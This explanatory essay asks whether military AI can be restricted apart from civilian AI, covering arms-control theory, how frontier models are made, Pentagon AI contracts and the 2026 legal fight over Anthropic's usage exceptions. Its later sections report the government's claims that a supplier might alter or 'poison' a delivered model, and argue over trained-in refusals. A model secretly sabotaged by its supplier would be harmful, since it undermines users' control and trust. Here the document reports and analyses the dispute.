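# Restricting Military AI Alone, or Shaping AI Development as a Whole

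## What are the two strategies, and where do armed forces get their AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when helicopters need maintenance, move supplies, draft contracts, sort drone footage and pick out possible targets, among other tasks. The Pentagon (the US defence ministry, which the current administration calls the Department of War) is building more than 300 projects with AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) takes that figure from an October review by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. Many AI researchers and international organisations have long argued that weapons that act with little human control could endanger soldiers and civilians and escalate wars quickly.

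People who share that worry have two strategies. A military-only restriction limits how armed forces develop, buy or use AI but leaves civilian AI unrestricted. General shaping influences how companies and governments develop and release advanced AI for all users, military and civilian. A treaty against autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) is a military-only restriction. A law that makes every developer test its most capable models before release is general shaping, even if legislators wrote it mainly with armies in mind.

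Critics often argue that restricting only military AI is impractical because armed forces use the same models, chips and companies as everyone else. They largely do, at least in the United States, but how impractical that makes a restriction depends on what it forbids.

### Development, products and uses

The most sweeping version would keep defence ministries out of AI development altogether, with no military laboratories working on AI, no military grants to universities and no joint projects with companies. Few proposals go that far. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes some of the way, calling for declarations that disclose military funding and affiliations and commit to separating civilian from military personnel, models, infrastructure and funding. Part of the motive is to protect civilians who work in AI. If an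 army builds a university's model into an autonomous weapon, the university might become a lawful target.

A less sweeping version leaves armed forces free to build whatever they can but denies them products. For example, companies might refuse to sell them models, or governments might refuse licences for the chips. A determined state, however, can make its own. *Mind the Gap* (2024) suggests separating commercial from military models on security grounds, since nobody can fully trace the data and human labour behind a commercial model, and adversaries may exploit that. It adds that states may therefore choose to build models exclusively for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Losing access to commercial models would give a state another reason to do so.

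The narrowest version is a use restriction, which bans a particular act whatever technology performs it. For example, a rule might ban letting a machine select human targets. An army could still buy the same model as a bank and use it to run its payroll and supply depots. It would break the rule only if it let the model select human targets.

People who call restrictions on military AI infeasible usually mean the two broader versions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge an absolute ban on all military applications "likely infeasible" because AI is widely available and has countless civilian uses, but they think states may be able to prohibit or regulate specific applications. CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Every army uses electricity, and nobody proposes to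 cut off the supply, but soldiers are still forbidden to use it on prisoners, and that rule never required anyone to control generators.

Dasdan (2025), a consultant, takes a gloomier view in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. Dasdan argues that coordination is harder on AI than it was on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, partly because AI's civilian and military uses are inseparable, barriers to entry are low, and verification (checking that the parties to an agreement comply) is difficult. But the argument concerns AI development in general, where each competitor gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. If the argument is right, it counts against shaping AI development as a whole at least as much as against restricting military AI.

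### How a frontier model is made and delivered

Knowing how companies make AI helps in assessing the claim that soldiers and civilians use the same AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. To make one, developers fill data centres with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. They also gather huge amounts of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it, for instance by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful content.

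The next stage is pre-training. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. It guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After trillions of these corrections, the weights hold much usable information about language, facts and computer code. Researchers call the total number of arithmetic operations the training compute and measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pre-training takes so much hardware and data that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, it is particularly sensitive to policies that affect access to either.

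Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, many of them written or labelled by hand. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, decline certain requests or handle specialist vocabulary. One organisation can fine-tune a model that another pre-trained, so an army or its contractor can adapt a finished commercial model. Pre-training, the most expensive part of the work, is therefore complete before anyone has to decide whether the customer is a hospital or an army.

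Most customers never hold a model's weights. They use it through a website or connect their own software to the company's servers. Because the company runs the model, it can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. Secret military work cannot be done this way. The Pentagon's SIPRNet, for classified information, and JWICS, for top-secret material, are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. For a model to work there, a copy of its weights has to be on machines inside the closed network, and the supplier can then see only as much of its use as the military customer agrees to show.

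Some arrangements fall in between. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, offers military versions of commercial models within a government environment. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that data will stay isolated there and will not be used to train its public models. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, needs no supplier once it has been downloaded.

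A hospital and a military targeting staff can use the same AI model, with identical weights, to summarise documents. The hospital gives it eighty pages of notes on a patient and asks for one page, with allergies and current drugs at the top. The targeting staff gives it eighty pages of intelligence reports on a building and asks for one page, with the people who go in and out at the top. The two uses differ in the documents supplied and in what somebody does after reading the summary. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that in many cases the military uses AI the way civilians do, for rote tasks that would take people hours or days. As examples of how AI can help command centres, she gave summarising information and looking through surveillance feeds for potential targets.

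### From state projects to commercial suppliers

Military AI is much older than chatbots. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, goes back to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. It also describes the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, software from the late 1980s that helped the US military plan the transport of people and supplies. In 2017 the Pentagon and Google launched Project Maven, which used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data. Palantir, a data-analysis company that is now a major defence contractor, later took over Maven.

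Systems like these each did one kind of job. Foundation models, which include today's frontier models, are general-purpose by contrast. A company trains one for the mass market, and customers then adapt it to nearly any use, including war. The Belfer Center paper finds that the private sector is ahead of the public sector at every stage of production, from designing chips to training the largest models.

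The Pentagon's purchases reflect this. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement. The office described a "commercial-first approach" and wanted the companies to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question (CDAO, 2025). It did not specify missions, but the department had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

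On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined within hours, which is why the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight. The approval covers both secret networks and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not give prices or starting dates. It was unclear how much would change for Amazon and Microsoft, which had long worked in classified environments. Anthropic was absent after a dispute over the terms of military use. Until shortly before, its Claude had been the only AI model available on the classified network, according to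 Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*.

According to the May announcement, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil in the five months since it opened with a version of Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, reported that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the platform by the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok were added. In September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that weekly use had exceeded the total reported for the end of August.

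Those numbers show that the platform reaches many people, but they are weaker evidence of dependence, because the 1.3 million includes anyone who had tried it and most military work is unclassified and routine, such as personnel files, logistics and contracting. At least one US official found the civilian tools better, telling Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

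Commercial models have reached work closer to combat too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that personnel using Palantir's Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT there and found Grok faster. So a defence contractor's product may well contain a commercial model, and counting the two as separate sources of supply can mislead. User counts on an office platform don't show where armed forces get the specialised software that steers a drone or recognises a vehicle through a missile's camera.

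Armed forces still make some tools themselves, but they increasingly build them on tools they have bought. The CDAO is retiring GAMECHANGER, an in-house search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. A Pentagon task force working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The task force builds such tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven.

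Military work in China also draws on commercial AI. According to the Belfer Center paper, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a foundation model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. One university project is much weaker evidence than the Pentagon's contracts, but it fits China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties the civilian AI sector to the military.

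Nuclear technology, by contrast, began as a military project. In the 1940s the US government ran the Manhattan Project under the Army, paid for the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and kept the knowledge secret. Civilian power stations followed in the 1950s, on terms that governments set. Bowne (2023) argues in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that national security needs and federal money drove other military technologies, whereas commercial industry funds and advances most AI, for civilian purposes. This limits what keeping defence ministries out of AI development could achieve. There would almost certainly have been no American bomb in 1945 if the US Army had stayed out of nuclear physics in 1942. But if every defence ministry closed its AI programmes, companies would still train frontier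 models for office workers and programmers, and armies could buy them.

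## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

If armies and civilians use the same models, a state that promises to limit its military AI can continue military work while claiming it is civilian, and its rivals know this. They will probably limit their own military AI only if they can check that the state is keeping its promise, which usually means telling military activity from similar civilian activity. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make the main theoretical argument that such checks will not work for AI.

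Nearly every technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. States have limited battleships while building cargo ships, and missiles while launching satellites. So the fact that AI is dual-use is not enough to show that military AI can't be restricted on its own.

### Distinguishability and integration

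Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate it high or low based on four attributes. The first is physical difference, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is whether military goods need their own equipment and production methods or come off the same line as civilian ones. The third is where and how armies station the technology. The fourth is how quickly a civilian version can be turned into a weapon, because other states have time to notice if conversion takes years.

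When military and civilian technology are hard to tell apart, states need more information to catch cheating, which requires either better spies or more intrusive inspections. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, and Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war material in a country with about 7,000 factories. Many machines could serve either purpose, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which Germany could hardly refuse because it had lost the war.

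A state that has not lost a war can refuse foreign inspections, and a technology's integration helps explain when it will. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of jobs the technology does and by how cheap it is to add another unit. Foreign inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little beyond the country's nuclear capacity, but at a civilian drone factory they may learn how the country builds its other drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how a company makes its best batteries.

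Distinguishability therefore determines how much inspection an agreement needs, and integration determines how much that inspection harms the country that allows it. Together they give four predictions, shown here with the number of historical episodes that Vaynman and Volpe place in each cell.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects for agreement (2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects: states can agree if they avoid or restrict inspections (16 episodes, such as warships) |
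| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states can agree on narrow limits with intrusive inspections (6 episodes, such as nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": states need inspections they cannot accept (5 episodes, such as cyber weapons) |

The evidence covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed character over time and are counted more than once, which makes 29 episodes in total. Drones, for example, were easy to recognise as military until 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Small civilian and military models then came to look much alike.

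The outcomes mostly fit the predictions. In the sixteen episodes of recognisable but widespread technology, states often reached some limit, and in eight instances they relied entirely on their own intelligence services to check compliance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because spies could recognise a battleship under construction. In the six episodes of niche technology that is hard to recognise, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons but not on early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. The five dead-zone episodes (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970) produced one arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

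Two of the cells contain very few cases. The case files also list each technology's grade alongside the outcome of the talks, so whoever assigned the grade probably knew the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. The histories of particular weapons are more persuasive than the totals.

### Missiles and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and US intelligence had concluded in a 1962 estimate that the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. The American plan therefore required both countries to declare their factories for missiles and space boosters, announce every launch and let observers inspect the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused the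 inspections, and the proposal failed.

Space rockets and missiles became more different around 1970. Space rockets became larger, kept using liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles increasingly used solid fuel, which is already inside the rocket, and armies put them in hardened silos or on mobile launchers so they could survive an attack and fire at short notice. By 1971 US intelligence could easily tell them apart. In the SALT I and SALT II arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

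Spy satellites had also improved, the Soviet arsenal had caught up, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the improvement to differences in the rockets and launch facilities, not to better cameras. But their own archival research shows that the 1964 failure had several causes. The Soviet Union did not want a freeze while it was behind and expected to catch up, and American officials privately worried that some inspections would expose secrets about US warheads.

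Military satellites became harder to tell apart from civilian ones over time. Early satellites could do few jobs, and their orbits and radio signals often revealed their purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but included no inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a serious violation. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since a missile delivers a warhead more cheaply. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it.

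Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove that. The Americans also suspected the Soviet Union of hiding weapons on satellites. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration judged a comprehensive ban impossible to verify and warned that inspections could reveal too much about other US systems. In the late 1980s, American officials stressed that a ban would need on-site inspections, which they were unwilling to accept themselves.

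The timing makes this good evidence. The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were stalling, and in 1987, during the years of the third failure, they agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles, with inspections. Bad relations alone cannot explain why only the missile talks succeeded. However, the two governments may simply have wanted missile limits more.

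The episodes also suggest that the dead zone is hard to leave. Space technology, drones and biotechnology all entered it from a better position as civilian use spread, and none of the five dead-zone technologies had left by 2020, when the data end. Even missiles may be moving back towards it. China and Iran have used mobile launchers for space rockets, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuelled space rocket.

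### The verdict on AI

Vaynman and Volpe turn to AI only at the end of their article, where they place it in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose deep inside opaque code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. But because armies and companies are putting AI into so many other things, a state that revealed one system might expose weaknesses in many. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts at international control will meet "insurmountable challenges", even once it is clearer what AI can do.

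They advise managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would agree not to take certain actions and would watch for the effects of those actions, without needing to know what software anyone owns. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

Their case study of cyber weapons gives some idea of what this approach can achieve. Russia repeatedly proposed treaties to ban such weapons, but the United States opposed them and none was adopted. States did accept narrower promises about conduct. In 2015 the United States and China agreed to curb industrial espionage, and in 2021 all UN member states accepted norms on state-sponsored cyberattacks. Those norms are not binding and include no means of checking compliance. States in the dead zone can evidently agree on behaviour, but such agreements give little reassurance to a government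 that fears cheating.

### AI as an enabling technology

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset covers only weapons and weapon platforms. They excluded components such as semiconductors, support systems such as railways, means of production, and technologies that enable or enhance weapons, such as electricity and combustion engines. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory to a kind of technology they did not test it on.

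That does not make the verdict wrong, and AI might be an even harder case than a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe quickly graded twelve of the technologies they had left out, and rated ten of them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as both indistinguishable and highly integrated. States have never limited any of the ten by international agreement, but Vaynman and Volpe caution against counting this in the theory's favour. Nobody had much to gain from a treaty against electricity, so the lack of one is little evidence of whether it was possible. Many people do, however, see something to gain from limiting military AI.

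States have instead limited some of the weapons that enabling technologies make possible. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of armoured vehicles, and inspectors counted them. Tanks fall outside the dead zone, even though the combustion engine, which works on the same principle in a tank and a bus, would fall within it.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likewise calls AI "the ultimate enabler". Image recognition performs the same underlying task whether it tags holiday photographs or, as in Project Maven, picks out objects in drone footage. But Horowitz thinks some of the most important military uses may have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial equivalent, and even military image recognition needs extra protection against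 enemies who try to fool it. If so, parts of military AI would be more distinctive than the dead-zone verdict suggests. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task. Today's general-purpose models weaken the point, since a contractor can now start from a commercial model even for specialised work.

The comparison with tanks also has a limit, as one of Horowitz's own examples shows. The MQ-9 Reaper is an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version flown by an algorithm would have different software but look the same from outside. Both would be recognizably military, but a rule against autonomous weapons has to tell them apart, and distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe define it, does not measure how hard that is.

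Inspectors also have no obvious tool for telling military AI from civilian AI. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons each type gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no equivalent test exists for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

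### Where military intent might show

A single grade for "AI" also hides differences between the stages of making and using a model. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework to foundation models at each stage. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for hardware.

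The early stages of a model's development get low ratings for how easily military and civilian AI can be told apart. Pre-training data is so general that it gives almost no indication of who will use the model. Fine-tuning data gives more, since satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, strongly suggest a military user. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a state could wait until late to convert a civilian model. The finished weights fit in a relatively small file, which makes them easy to move unnoticed.

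Computing power is easier to detect, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. These signs may show that someone is training a large model, but not what the model is for. Chips offer some clues, since battlefield equipment needs durability more than speed and can often use older designs. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on ordinary chips in an ordinary building. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) speculates that chips might one day detect that they are operating a military drone and lock themselves.

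Hardware is the easiest to distinguish because a missile or an armed drone is specialised, and outsiders can watch armies test and deploy it. Specialisation also limits what a system can do. For example, the US Navy's Aegis system can defend against short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones, so other countries can infer something from where it is stationed. A more general model might also predict the path of a long-range missile, but Hickey notes that the interceptors would still need changing. *The GPT Dilemma* concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more viable than limits on models.

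This helps with weapons but hardly at all with office work, because a targeting staff that summarises intelligence reports with the same model as a hospital has no special hardware to photograph. Hickey also proposes a rough measure of how far civilian progress spills over into military capabilities. If an x per cent improvement in civilian capabilities improves military capabilities by y per cent, a ratio of y to x close to 1 means that the two are hard to separate. In July 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings. The Pentagon has since put commercial models on its classified networks and into Maven, so the ratio has probably risen.

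Some people instead draw the line between the most powerful AI and the rest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities. Building it would currently require the very largest data centres, which distinguishes the work from most civilian AI, and nobody has integrated it yet because it does not exist. The paper acknowledges that the work could become harder to distinguish if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. But the companies best placed to build superintelligence also train frontier models for ordinary customers, so this line separates large projects from small ones, with military and civilian AI on both sides, and a limit drawn there would be a way of shaping AI development as a whole.

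### What counts as an AI weapon?

Negotiators have to define a forbidden system before anyone can detect it. Vaynman and Volpe define a weapon as an object used to inflict injury or damage on enemy personnel or materiel. A language model that summarises reports does not meet that definition, even if an officer orders a strike after reading the summary.

One possible definition of military AI covers any weapon that contains AI. It would include Aegis, which uses older forms of machine learning to shoot down missiles, and few navies would give up a defence like that. A narrower definition covers systems designed to identify and destroy targets by themselves. This is much clearer, and it excludes image classification and text generation. But it would also exclude software that ranks a thousand buildings as targets for an officer who approves each strike in a few seconds, which some people would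 consider just as dangerous.

Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, but other technologies pose the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe excluded information technology as too general, but treated "cyber weapons", meaning tools designed to break into computer systems or disrupt them, as a separate case. Similarly, they included lasers used as weapons but not those used for communication. States have also banned biological weapons, although some of the same microbes have peaceful uses. Negotiators could therefore probably define some AI weapons well enough to start talking, though the cyber case shows that a definition alone does not make cheating visible.

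A version of this question already arises in the laws of war. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* points out that it is unclear how this rule applies to models, training data and computing facilities that soldiers and civilians share. Because the test depends on what an object contributes to military action, two identical copies of a model could have a different legal status.

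### Is separation "structurally impossible"?

Dasdan made the boldest version of the infeasibility claim in December 2025, writing that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". The claim takes up two short paragraphs and one table row in a long paper that mostly argues for something else.

Dasdan argues at length about the game theory of AI development in general. If racing ahead is the best choice whatever the others do, and nobody can enforce restraint, then everyone will race, even though all would be better off holding back. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that racing is always the best choice. *The Manhattan Trap* disputes that assumption for superintelligence. If the technology endangers whoever builds it, each state would rather hold back if the others do. In any case, the game does not distinguish between military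 and civilian AI, so it cannot show that the two are inseparable.

Dasdan argues that military and civilian AI are inseparable because both use the same models, training techniques and hardware. This is largely true of general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that separating the two is impossible. Dasdan describes them as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and a restriction on use regulates deployment. The table also classes nuclear technology as separable, because power stations use less enriched uranium than bombs do. Vaynman and Volpe class it as indistinguishable, because the same plant can enrich uranium to either level. If they are right, states have already controlled an inseparable technology by inspecting it, and the case against restricting military AI alone must also rest on integration.

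Dasdan also says that verification would be impossible, and gives some reasons elsewhere in the paper. People can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. To prove that a drone is not autonomous, a state might have to share targeting software that would reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. The last reason is a good one and is essentially Vaynman and Volpe's argument about the security risk of inspection.

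The paper's main empirical evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Dasdan takes this to confirm that governance fails under competitive pressure. But Dasdan also describes these drones as mostly remotely piloted and physically observable, with manufacturing that outsiders can detect. If so, restraint failed because the two armies were at war and wanted drones, not because the drones were hard to recognise.

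Dasdan asserts that stopping military AI requires stopping economic AI, which would ruin a country's productivity. That may be true of a ban on everything an army could use, but a government could restrict how its own army uses AI without stopping economic AI. It might, however, struggle to convince its rivals that the army was obeying the restriction.

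## What happens when AI companies refuse some military uses?

AI companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models, by declining the work or by writing limits into the contract. Companies have done both with the Pentagon since 2018, and each time it found other suppliers.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven. Google let its contract lapse and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but Maven continued without Google. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and five months later Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI won Pentagon contracts.

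### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was willing to do a good deal of military work. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists what Anthropic's terms of use allowed the Pentagon to do by January 2026, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these exceptions as a danger at the time. It vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it to support top-secret projects with the exceptions in force.

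Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the exceptions in its Pentagon contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that monitoring software on Claude Gov gave them, and the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter a model or switch it off after delivering it. If an officer had ignored the contract, the only obstacle would have been any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

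The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon traded draft clauses by email for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government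 compel companies to supply it, to take Claude without the restrictions. A judge later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

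### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the American people must make decisions about the conduct of war. A supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

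The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Later, in a conversation with a software contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody produced evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Still, a commander planning a raid has good reason not to want to depend on a supplier's permission during it.

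Anthropic defended its two exceptions differently. On autonomous warfare, it argued, based on its own testing, that Claude was not reliable enough given the harm a mistake could cause. That argument would weaken as models improve. On surveillance, it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, rules that assume an analyst reads files one at a time may not stop a model from reading millions. If the law has such gaps, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent the surveillance they allow.

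A natural reply is that Congress, not a software company, should close such gaps. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic claimed a right to decide what it sold, and the Pentagon claimed a right to decide how it used what it had bought. Both claims are reasonable, and they conflict only if the Pentagon has to buy from Anthropic.

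The two sides describe the limits differently. In a November television interview, Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, which is friendly to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. The California court found that only the two exceptions remained in dispute by the end of the negotiations.

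### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, one in a federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. The law at issue, Section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin held that this language refers to hacking and other covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

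The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access delivered models, the government argued that the company might instead "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence for this and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

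Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

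The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

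This case concerned Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. It refers to "any person" instead of an "adversary", and its list of dangerous acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why this wording mattered. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should imply bad intent because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons.

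Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems because, as a legal analysis on Mondaq notes, training the model beforehand was enough.

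Every leading AI company routinely fine-tunes its models to decline some requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could therefore treat almost any commercial model as a supply chain risk if it disliked what the model refused to do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that the government could use this reading against any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review adds that the reading might even cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Anyone who hopes to influence military AI through how companies train their models now has to take this ruling into account.

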